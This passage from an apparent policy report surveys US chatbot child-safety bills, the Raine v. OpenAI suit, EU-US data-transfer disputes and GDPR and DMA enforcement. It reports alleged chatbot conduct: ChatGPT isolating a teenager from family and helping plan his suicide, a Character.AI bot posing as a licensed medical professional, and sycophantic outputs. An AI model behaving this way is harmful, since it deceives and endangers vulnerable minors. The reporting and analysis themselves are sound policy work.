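Only people injured by a violation can claim the law's damages of at least $1,000 per violation. If a company failed to show the reminder to 100,000 teenagers, damages could reach $100 million, but only if courts accepted that the missing reminder injured each of them, which the company would have good grounds to contest.

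New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect two months before California's and also requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders. Washington State and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that apply from January 2027. Washington's is closer to the European approach because it also restricts techniques that manipulate minors into prolonging an emotional relationship with a chatbot.

There were nearly 100 state chatbot bills as of August 2026, though most state bills never become law. That count comes from *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, which relies on a tracker kept by the Future of Privacy Forum. The paper's publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that has received funding from technology companies. The paper also lists Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Iowa among the states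 with laws or bills that take California's approach to suicide. Colorado's HB 1263 targets rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals to keep a child chatting.

Some legislators want to keep companion chatbots away from minors altogether. In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have allowed children to use only companions that were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could amount to a total ban. New York's legislature went further in June 2026 by unanimously passing S 9051, which would prohibit companies from offering companion chatbots to under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Despite the article's headline, the bill still needed the governor's signature, and ITIF was still calling it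 a proposal in August.

S 9051 forbids "unsafe features", including outputs that prioritise flattery or sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear. ITIF objects that nobody can define sycophancy precisely, and that some users see flattery where others see politeness. This is a fair criticism of the drafting. ITIF also argues against restricting sycophancy because a study in *Science* found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. But if children prefer sycophantic chatbots even when the advice is bad, competition for their attention will make the problem worse.

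Companies also have a commercial interest in how these laws define chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get states to exempt some of their key products. ITIF wants narrower definitions for a different reason, because a law against emotional dependency makes little sense for a shop's customer-service bot. A general conversational chatbot is a harder case when a lonely teenager uses it as a companion.

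### What the bills in Congress would do

| Bill | Stage in December 2026 | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 | Ban AI companions for under-18s and verify users' ages |
| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Approved by a Senate committee in August 2026 | Family accounts for under-13s and parental consent for teenagers |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | Approved by a Senate committee in August 2026 | No advertising to minors, and limits on memory |
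| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Introduced in the Senate in June 2026 | Safety by design, yearly audits and no advertising to minors |
| KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | Passed by the House in June 2026 | A broad online-safety package with some chatbot rules |

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. According to ITIF, it passed committee unanimously. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* (2026) reports a 22–0 vote on a bill that fits this description but doesn't name the bill.

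Companies could not enforce the ban without checking adults' ages too. ITIF opposes that, though it considers software that estimates age from a selfie more private than an identity check. It cites one provider, Yoti, whose software has a success rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds. That figure overstates the software's accuracy for this purpose, because Yoti counts a success whenever the software places the teenager under 25. A sixteen-year-old judged to be 23 would count.

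The CHATBOT Act, a bill from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, would put parents in charge of children's chatbot use. As introduced, it would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account. Their parents could limit the time they spend on it and what it remembers, turn off notifications and rewards, and receive a full record of the conversations. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. In this respect the bill is stricter than the EU KIDS Act, which would let a 16-year-old use ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

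The CHATBOT Act doesn't require age checks. Its duties apply when a company knows a user is a minor or the circumstances make this fairly obvious. A twelve-year-old who enters a false year of birth and asks only about football might never trigger them. The version that went through committee would also require companies to give teenagers the most protective settings by default, according to Cruz's remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

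The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, as Senator Ed Markey introduced it in March 2026, would bar companies from advertising to users they know to be minors, profiling them, or training models on their data. It would also bar push notifications, rewards for frequent use, and the typing bubbles that make a chatbot look like a person composing a message. The FTC would limit how long, within a single session, a chatbot could use what a minor had told it. This avoids the weakness in the EU proposal, under which a teenager could keep one conversation open for months.

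The committee debated that limit in August. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period, because a chatbot that remembers is better for activities such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory would put children at risk. The committee also removed parents' right to sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (EPIC, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group that had endorsed the bill, still supports it. Without private lawsuits, enforcement would depend on how many cases the FTC and state attorneys general chose to bring.

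The closest American counterpart to the EU KIDS Act is a Senate bill, the *SAFE KIDS Act*. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, unveiled it on 23 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The bill would require companies to treat every user as a child unless they had verified that the user was an adult. It would also require them to assess risks before launch, before each major update and once a year.

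An independent auditor would then test the chatbot each year through controlled accounts, without reading real children's conversations. The auditor could not have taken money from any chatbot provider in the previous three years. This rule is a strong safeguard against conflicts of interest, but it could leave few qualified auditors, since a firm that audited one provider would apparently have to wait three years before auditing any provider again.

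Unlike Article 14, the bill also lists specific behaviours, including outputs designed to isolate a child from family or friends, discourage breaks, or encourage the child to keep secrets from a parent. But the drafting is flawed because it presents these behaviours as examples of output that would lead a child to believe they are talking to a human. A company whose chatbot urged a girl not to log off could argue that she was never misled, because the chatbot also told her every few minutes that it was AI. The sponsors could fix this by making each behaviour a separate violation.

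Penalties would be $1,000 per violation per user, and $10,000 for some wilful violations, so one missing safeguard that affected a million children could cost a company $1 billion. A less prominent clause may matter more to European regulators. It would let a company meet the audit requirement with an audit under a comparable foreign law, and the age-check requirement with a system that complied with a similar foreign law, if the FTC was satisfied. OpenAI might then be able to reuse work it does for the EU. None of the European laws in the previous section is known to accept American audits in the same way.

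The House has its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, also called the KIDS Act but unrelated to the EU KIDS Act. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reports that a committee approved it 28–24 in March 2026, with every Democrat opposed. By June the two parties had agreed on changes, including privacy provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The House then passed it 267–117. Its chatbot rules include crisis referrals and exempt chatbots on retail sites.

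The main obstacle to a compromise is a disagreement about social media, so the chatbot provisions could easily fail over an issue that has little to do with chatbots. Senators want a "duty of care", a general obligation on platforms to prevent certain harms to minors. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House left it out. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes the competing Senate bill as a challenge for the package.

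Congress also has little time left to act. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it unlikely that Congress would take major action on AI before the November elections. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but the committee votes will no longer count.

### A privacy law that stops at thirteen

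The main federal law protecting children online is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. The rule applies when a service is aimed at children or the company actually knows a user is under 13. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation.

COPPA is the main reason so many American services set their minimum age at 13. It gives them little incentive to check whether users are telling the truth about their age, because a general-audience service has extra duties if it knows a user is under 13. COPPA does not protect children once they turn 13. It also regulates data rather than what a chatbot says, so a company with a parent's consent could run a companion that encouraged a ten-year-old to depend on it without breaking COPPA.

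The FTC has updated its rules under COPPA, and most of the changes have been binding since April 2026. Companies now need separate consent to share a child's data with third parties unless the service requires the sharing. The FTC does not consider sharing data to train AI a requirement of the service. The Senate has passed a bill, COPPA 2.0, that would extend the law to teenagers under 17. It passed in March, on the same day as the House committee vote (QOSHE, *House and Senate get action on kids' online safety*, 2026).

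The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices that affect users of any age. In January 2025 it referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI to the Justice Department, alleging risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In September, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency ordered seven companies to explain how they handle children's use of companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked about safety testing, age restrictions and the use of personal information, among other things.

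These orders are part of a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC would have to open a separate case to penalize a company. In July 2026, ten months after the orders, eWeek still described the FTC as examining the market. The study could still be useful because the companies have internal tests and usage data that surveys of teenagers cannot supply.

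### What families and states have taken to court

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

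The main claim in *Raine v. OpenAI* is that ChatGPT was a defective product. In California, a design can be found defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and the court considers whether a safer design was feasible. The Raines point to features such as memory, a human-like manner and constant agreement. Safety by design involves much the same question, but here a court considers it after a child has died, and for that one child instead of all users.

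OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam had considered suicide before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he bypassed its safeguards. It also cites its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The two sides are therefore likely to argue most about whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The flagged messages are strong evidence that OpenAI could have known of the danger, but they do not prove that a different design would have saved him.

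Section 230, a 1996 law, shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. It will probably protect chatbot makers less than it has protected social networks, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit against a chatbot maker, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead.

Lawsuits can change products long before a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month after the Raines sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuit was one reason, though there may have been others. The controls were also available to users outside the United States.

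States also sue chatbot companies. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had presented itself as a licensed medical professional. This claim is much easier to prove than emotional dependency, because the state can show a court the chatbot's words and check whether a licence exists.

In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in the largest state action against a technology company over children. They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep young people hooked and had collected data from under-13s in breach of COPPA. Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026, but reports differ on the sum, the terms and the states that signed, so it is not a reliable benchmark for European fines. The settlement may also have little direct effect on chatbots, because the 2023 complaint was about social media. However, the states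 could bring similar claims about AI. In August 2025, after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold them accountable for harming children.

### Can Washington stop the states?

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Technology companies have a reason to want this, since one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty. The White House argues that state rules will slow the United States in its competition with China.

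Congress twice rejected federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025. In the summer the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, and in December lawmakers left preemption out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). President Trump then announced a "ONE RULE" executive order. StateScoop reported that an earlier draft would have created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and restricted federal funding for states that enforced them. The order he signed on 11 December kept both measures.

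An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 243 still took effect three weeks later. The order also asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress but told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. This exception protects children's chatbot laws less than many people assumed, because it limits only what the White House asks Congress to pass. It does not expressly stop the task force from suing California over SB 243, although a lawsuit against a child-protection law would be politically awkward.

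Child safety had been an exception to proposed federal preemption of state AI laws, but in 2026 it became part of the bargain. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration was offering to support federal online-safety laws, including age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws. The administration was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*. She was a surprising choice because in 2025 she had negotiated a weaker moratorium and then withdrawn her support a day later, which helped to defeat it. But she is also a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, so she had something to gain from a deal.

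A House draft from the same month would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports. Its effect would depend largely on how courts interpreted "development". California could probably keep its rule requiring a reminder every three hours, because the rule concerns how a company operates its chatbot. New York's proposed ban on sycophantic outputs is more likely to be preempted, because a company might have to retrain its model to comply and could argue that the state was regulating development.

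The children's bills themselves would mostly leave state laws in place. S. 4199, as introduced, would override only conflicting state laws and let states protect minors more strongly. The SAFE KIDS Act would preserve state laws that are at least as protective. Under either bill, a company would still have to follow California's rules in California. In March, Democrats objected to the preemption language in the House package, and the June changes were partly meant to address those objections.

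Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November elections but thinks the new Congress could set a federal standard.

### Should parents decide?

ITIF makes the most detailed case for parental controls over bans. It argues that children differ, and that a parent usually knows better than a legislator whether a particular fifteen-year-old can handle a companion chatbot. It also argues that a ban would deprive young people of support when nobody else is available, force adults to prove their age, and fail to stop many of the children it was meant to protect. ITIF would instead let parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for this mark, without collecting anyone's identity documents.

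This approach depends on parents knowing that their children use chatbots, because a parent who does not know has no reason to look for the settings. Many parents do not know. In the French survey discussed earlier, parents reported much lower weekly use among 11- and 12-year-olds than the children did, though some of the difference could come from children exaggerating or parents understanding the question differently.

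Parents who know about the controls may still not use them. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them (2%) had linked their accounts to a parent's. Parents might use chatbot controls more, since they have now read about cases such as Adam Raine's, but a system that relies on most parents acting would need a far higher rate.

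Some parents would also misuse the controls. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the digital-rights group EFF, criticises Cruz's bill. ITIF likes the bill's emphasis on parents but shares some of the concern, warning that complete conversation logs could expose teenagers who ask about their sexuality or health and whose parents do not have their best interests in mind. Teenagers who know that a parent can read everything may also stop asking for help.

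The SAFE KIDS Act would require companies to show parents which chatbots a child used and for how long, but not to hand over transcripts. Companies would also have to alert parents if the child was at imminent risk of suicide, unless there was reason to think that telling them would make things worse. The companies' own safety duties would apply even if parents never opened the settings.

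## How did the dispute over personal data unfold?

Europe and the United States have argued over personal data for more than 25 years. An EU rule conflicted with American practice, so negotiators agreed on an arrangement that let companies carry on. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down after a challenge, and later did the same to its replacement. Data kept flowing throughout, and a challenge to the third arrangement is now before the court.

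In 1995, an EU directive restricted the export of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The Austrian privacy group noyb explains in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the aim was to stop companies from avoiding European privacy law by sending data abroad. The GDPR kept the restriction. The simplest way to lift it is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The United States has no general privacy law like Europe's, so the Commission approved a scheme that individual companies could join.

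| Arrangement | In force | What the United States offered | What the EU courts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | Companies' promises, which the FTC could enforce | Invalid: government access was too broad and Europeans had no remedy |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | Assurances about surveillance, and an ombudsperson | Invalid: surveillance was still too broad and the ombudsperson lacked independence and power |
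| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | New limits on surveillance, and a review court | Valid, according to the General Court in 2025; appeal pending |

### Two agreements and two judgments

Under Safe Harbor, an American company promised the Commerce Department that it would follow seven privacy principles. The FTC could treat a broken promise as deception. More than 4,000 companies joined. But companies could set the principles aside whenever national security required it, so the scheme did little to restrain the US government.

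That exception became important in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data American agencies obtained from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who later founded noyb, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate, partly because the European Commission had approved Safe Harbor, so Schrems went to court.

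In October 2015 the Court of Justice ruled in his favour in a judgment now known as *Schrems I*. The judges objected to laws that gave authorities general access to the content of people's messages, and to the lack of any legal way for Europeans to see, correct or erase their data. They also held that protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. The court could annul only the Commission's decision and had no power over American surveillance law, so officials in Brussels had to replace a scheme they had defended.

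Most companies switched to standard contractual clauses, a model contract in which the recipient abroad promises to protect the data. Regulators gave them until the end of January 2016. Hamburg's data protection authority later fined Adobe, Unilever and the drinks maker Punica for relying on Safe Harbor too long, but the largest fine was €11,000.

Privacy Shield followed in July 2016. The United States gave written assurances about limits on bulk surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. Congress also gave Europeans a right to sue federal agencies over some misuse of their records. The Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, in *Schrems II*. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both defeats to the failure of US surveillance practices to meet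 EU standards for privacy and redress.

One problem in 2020 was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad and compels American companies to help. The judges found that this surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary. The ombudsperson was also no substitute for a court, because she belonged to the executive branch and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

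The second judgment also weakened the model contracts. They remained valid, but a company using them now had to check whether the law in the receiving country allowed the recipient to keep its promises. A contract cannot release an American company from its obligations under Section 702. Companies encrypted some data, moved some to European servers and wrote long assessments of the remaining risk. Many transfers continued on this uncertain basis for three years.

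### Meta's fine and its warning

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had the most to lose. In its February 2022 annual report, it warned investors that it would probably be unable to offer either service in Europe without a new agreement. After newspapers reported this as a threat, Meta publicly denied that it was threatening to leave.

In May 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine at the time. It also gave the company about five months to suspend its transfers of personal data to the United States and six to stop storing the unlawfully transferred data there. The DPC had not wanted to impose a fine, but other European authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, which settles such disagreements, required one.

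Meta appealed and stayed in Europe. In July, before the deadline for suspending transfers, the Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework, which gave Meta another legal basis for sending data to the United States, so nobody found out whether it would have withdrawn. The fine came almost ten years after Schrems's first complaint and equalled about 1% of Meta's 2022 revenue. Europe brought in more than a fifth of that revenue, so leaving would have been far more expensive than paying. The warning is weaker evidence of Meta's intentions than the headlines suggested, because a listed company must tell investors about serious risks even if it does not expect them to happen.

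### The third agreement

To make the new framework possible, President Biden issued an executive order in October 2022 that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. He also had a Data Protection Review Court set up to hear Europeans' complaints. noyb, which has fought these agreements for years, correctly objects that this "court" is part of the Justice Department and that its independence rests on an order the president can change at any time.

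The first challenge came from Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He sued in a personal capacity, though he also sits on the board of the French data protection authority (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found the review court independent enough, partly because the US attorney general could remove its judges only for cause. It also held that bulk collection did not need advance approval if a court could review it afterwards.

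The judges assessed the framework as it stood when the Commission approved it in July 2023, so they did not have to decide what it meant for the framework when President Trump removed the Democratic members of a surveillance oversight board in January 2025. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and still untested at the Court of Justice.

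Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's notice of the case, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), lists the United States as a party alongside the Commission and Ireland. A year later the court had still not ruled, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). By then more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework.

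A new problem arose in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. EU law requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision approving the framework. In July the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to review it.

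Officials on both sides have been calmer. Duball quotes Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, as saying he sees no "practical impact". Louisa Klingvall of the Commission pointed out that the ruling chiefly concerns the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. This distinguishes it from the two Schrems cases but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the EU requires independent supervision for commercial data too.

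Latombe's appeal probably won't settle this, since the General Court considered only the situation in 2023. Schrems told the IAPP in August that his team was drafting a separate challenge. His first case took just over two years from complaint to judgment and his second about four and a half, so the framework could last some time even if he is right.

### When Washington wanted data from Dublin

The United States has also claimed authority over data in Europe. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin. It handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The American government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve them without leaving the United States.

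Microsoft lost at first but won on appeal in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question a month later with the CLOUD Act. The act requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The court dismissed the case in April because there was nothing left to decide.

This puts companies in a difficult position because, under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order is not by itself a sufficient reason to hand over personal data unless an international agreement provides for it. The UK signed such an agreement with the United States in 2019. The EU began its own talks that year but still had no agreement six years later. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval.

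Storing a teenager's conversations with an American chatbot on a European server therefore does not prevent American investigators from obtaining them. The CLOUD Act probably covers a service such as ChatGPT, which stores what its users write. The case also weakens any complaint that only Europe applies its laws beyond its borders.

### Thirteen in one country, sixteen in another

Even within the EU, countries have not agreed on the age at which children can consent to the use of their data without a parent. In 2012 the Commission proposed requiring online services to get a parent's consent for children under 13, the same age as in the American law COPPA. During the final negotiations, lawmakers raised the age to 16 but let each country lower it to as little as 13. By 2024, nine countries used 16, including Germany and Ireland; five used 15, including France; six used 14, including Italy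 and Spain; and the other seven used 13, including Sweden and Portugal.

A fourteen-year-old can therefore give valid consent in Stockholm but not in Berlin. This difference matters less than it seems, because Article 8 applies only if a company relies on consent as its legal basis for using the data. If it relies on a contract or its own legitimate interests, it does not need a parent's consent under that article, as Bird & Bird's *Global Comparative Review* explains. Even when consent is the basis, the company need only make "reasonable efforts" to verify that a parent gave it.

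WhatsApp applied one minimum age across the EU rather than making separate versions for countries with different age limits. It raised the minimum to 16 in 2018, without any serious check, and lowered it back to 13 in 2024. Products that must check ages properly may still end up with different national versions, because a company cannot then cover the whole continent by changing a line in its terms of service.

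The largest fines over children's data concerned default settings rather than the age of consent. In September 2022 the Irish regulator fined Instagram €405 million. Instagram had let teenagers open business accounts that published their phone numbers or email addresses, and had made children's personal accounts public by default. A year later the regulator fined TikTok €345 million. TikTok's accounts for children were also public by default, and its "family pairing" feature let an adult link to a teenager's account without proving they were the parent.

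Both companies appealed in court, and neither fine is known to have been overturned or finally upheld. Such appeals also delay payment, because an Irish data protection fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. The companies had changed their settings well before the fines. TikTok made the accounts of under-16s private in January 2021, and Instagram began doing so for new users of that age six months later.

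These cases moved partly towards safety by design. A public account is a design choice, and the GDPR requires companies to build data protection into their products and default settings. According to Bird & Bird, the Irish decisions also indicate that companies should assess the risks to children whom their terms exclude. Many chatbots use a neutral age gate, which only asks for a date of birth, but in one case the European Data Protection Board indicated that it did not regard such a gate as effective age verification.

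### Data law reaches chatbots

When chatbots became popular, the GDPR was the only EU-wide law that a regulator could use against them quickly. The Garante acted against Replika in February 2023 because of risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, as Inquirer's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023) reported. The regulator used data law to address a concern about what the chatbot might say.

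Luka told the Garante that Replika would detect users who described themselves as under 18 and ask them to confirm their age again. A girl who mentioned that she was fourteen could then give a false date of birth. Luka also restricted sexual conversations to people already using Replika on 1 February 2023. The chatbot was unavailable in Italy by then, so the restriction affected new users elsewhere. An Italian order about data thus seems to have helped change how a chatbot behaved in other countries, although Luka may have had other reasons.

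In 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million for lacking a valid legal basis, a poor privacy policy and missing age checks. The GDPR has no rule about emotional dependence, so the fine did not turn on whether Replika had caused it in anyone. The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model.

The order that took ChatGPT offline in Italy in spring 2023 followed a data breach on 20 March. The Garante soon set conditions for ChatGPT's return. According to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had to ask for users' ages immediately and, by the end of September, install an age-verification system to keep out children under 13 and teenagers without a parent's consent.

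When OpenAI returned to Italy, it asked users to confirm that they were over 13 and, if they were minors, that a parent had agreed, as Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes. A child could pass this check by clicking a button. OpenAI also let European users keep their conversations out of training. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for the lack of age verification, and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

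OpenAI never had to pay the fine. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025, on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), was based entirely on which country's regulator was in charge. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's establishment in the EU on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The judge held that the case belonged in Ireland once the subsidiary had been recognised.

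The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before February 2024, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge rejected this distinction. She relied on an opinion of the European Data Protection Board that pending cases move to the new lead regulator, and she reasoned that nobody should have to examine the merits of a case to find out who may decide it. She did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, so the judgment doesn't clear ChatGPT of any of the alleged breaches.

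*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the ruling, argues that it may leave nobody able to punish OpenAI for the launch, because Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's establishment there, which did not exist at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot a dozen European authorities are investigating, could in theory stop them all by opening an office in one member state just before the first fine. A rule that lets a company choose its regulator after an investigation has started is a bad one for children's products, which may reach millions of users before the company has a European office, although the judge had a reasonable case for a simple rule about who decides. The Court of Justice could settle the matter if another national court referred it.

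Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that no other European regulator had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by the time of the ruling. Days earlier, a court in Luxembourg had annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator had not properly considered fault and proportionality.

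Regulators have achieved more without fines. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the Italian ban with real changes to ChatGPT within weeks. It also describes how the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to wait nearly a year before training its AI on Europeans' public posts. The same regulator went to court to make X stop using such posts to train Grok, and X agreed within about a month. In each case the regulator could delay or interrupt something the company wanted to do immediately, whereas a fine was years away and might not survive an appeal.

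The Garante has nevertheless continued to issue fines. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind Character.AI, €158,000. It found weaknesses in the company's age verification and safeguards for minors, and the company had been late to assess the risks to users' data and to appoint an EU representative. A fine that small is unlikely to influence a large chatbot company. Adnkronos' *Il Garante della privacy italiano sanziona Meta per 805 milioni di euro* (2026) reports that in November the Garante fined Meta €805 million because Facebook had read photos and videos on users' phones without telling them. Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the company may well try the argument that worked for OpenAI.

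### Why a chatbot cannot have an adequacy decision

The data agreements authorised a definite act, the transfer of personal data to an American company. The Commission could approve these transfers with one decision, thousands of companies could sign up to the same terms, and a court could cancel the approval with one judgment. A similar arrangement for chatbots would require a finding that American child-safety rules are essentially equivalent to European ones, so that a chatbot complying with the American rules could be offered in Europe. But the United States has no national standard to assess. The behaviour that the proposed EU KIDS Act would restrict also varies between conversations and may change whenever a company updates its model.

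European and American negotiators could agree to accept each other's age checks or independent audits, as the SAFE KIDS Act would allow the United States to do. They would still have to agree on what chatbots may say to lonely young teenagers.

A political deal over chatbots would also be harder to challenge in court. Schrems could attack Safe Harbor because the Commission had adopted a formal decision that a court could annul. If American pressure led the Commission to be more lenient with chatbot companies, it might open fewer investigations rather than adopt a formal decision, and a private citizen would find that much harder to overturn.

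Meta could not fully comply with *Schrems II* while continuing to send readable data to the United States, because only the US government could change Section 702. Chatbot companies do not face the same obstacle. No American law requires OpenAI to encourage emotional dependence in European teenagers or to remember their earlier conversations, so it can change ChatGPT for them without waiting for a transatlantic agreement. A warning from OpenAI that it might have to leave Europe would therefore be harder to believe than Meta's was.

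## How did the dispute over platform rules unfold?

Courts did most to disrupt the data agreements, but the European Commission drives the dispute over platform rules because it enforces the DMA and the heaviest duties of the DSA itself. It decides when to open a case, how long to negotiate and how much to fine, so Washington has a single institution to pressure.

The DMA, the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies, applies to firms the Commission has named "gatekeepers". In September 2023, the Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The maximum fine under the DMA is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences, compared with 6% under the DSA.

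The table shows how long the main cases took. A preliminary finding is the Commission's formal accusation, which the company can answer before any decision.

| Case | Law | Opened | Months to preliminary finding | Further months to fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, App Store rules | DMA | March 2024 | 3 | 10 | €500 million |
| Meta, consent to personalised advertising | DMA | March 2024 | 3 | 10 | €200 million |
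| X, transparency | DSA | December 2023 | 7 | 17 | €120 million |
| Temu, illegal products | DSA | October 2024 | 9 | 10 | €200 million |
| AliExpress, illegal products | DSA | March 2024 | 15 | 13 | €550 million |
| Google, search and app store | DMA | March 2024 | 12 | 16 | €890 million |
| Meta, children under 13 | DSA | May 2024 | 23 | No decision yet | None yet |

### The first DMA fines

On 23 April 2025, three weeks after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, the European Commission fined Apple and Meta. Apple had stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made European users of Facebook and Instagram choose between paying a subscription and accepting personalised advertising. The Commission thought users should also have an equivalent free service that used less of their data.

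Each fine was about 0.15% of the company's yearly revenue. Meta's head of global affairs nevertheless compared the decision to a multibillion-dollar tariff, and Apple complained that it was being unfairly targeted. Both companies appealed the fines.

Apple and Meta also changed their products in Europe. In June 2025 Apple let EU developers promote outside offers more freely, but under a complicated new fee system. Meta had introduced a free option with less personalised advertising in November 2024, before the fine, and it promised a clearer choice from January 2026.

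The threat of daily penalties, as well as the fines, probably persuaded the companies to comply. If a company ignores a decision under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Commission can add penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. At the maximum rate, Meta would have paid another €200 million in about ten days.

### X and its appeal

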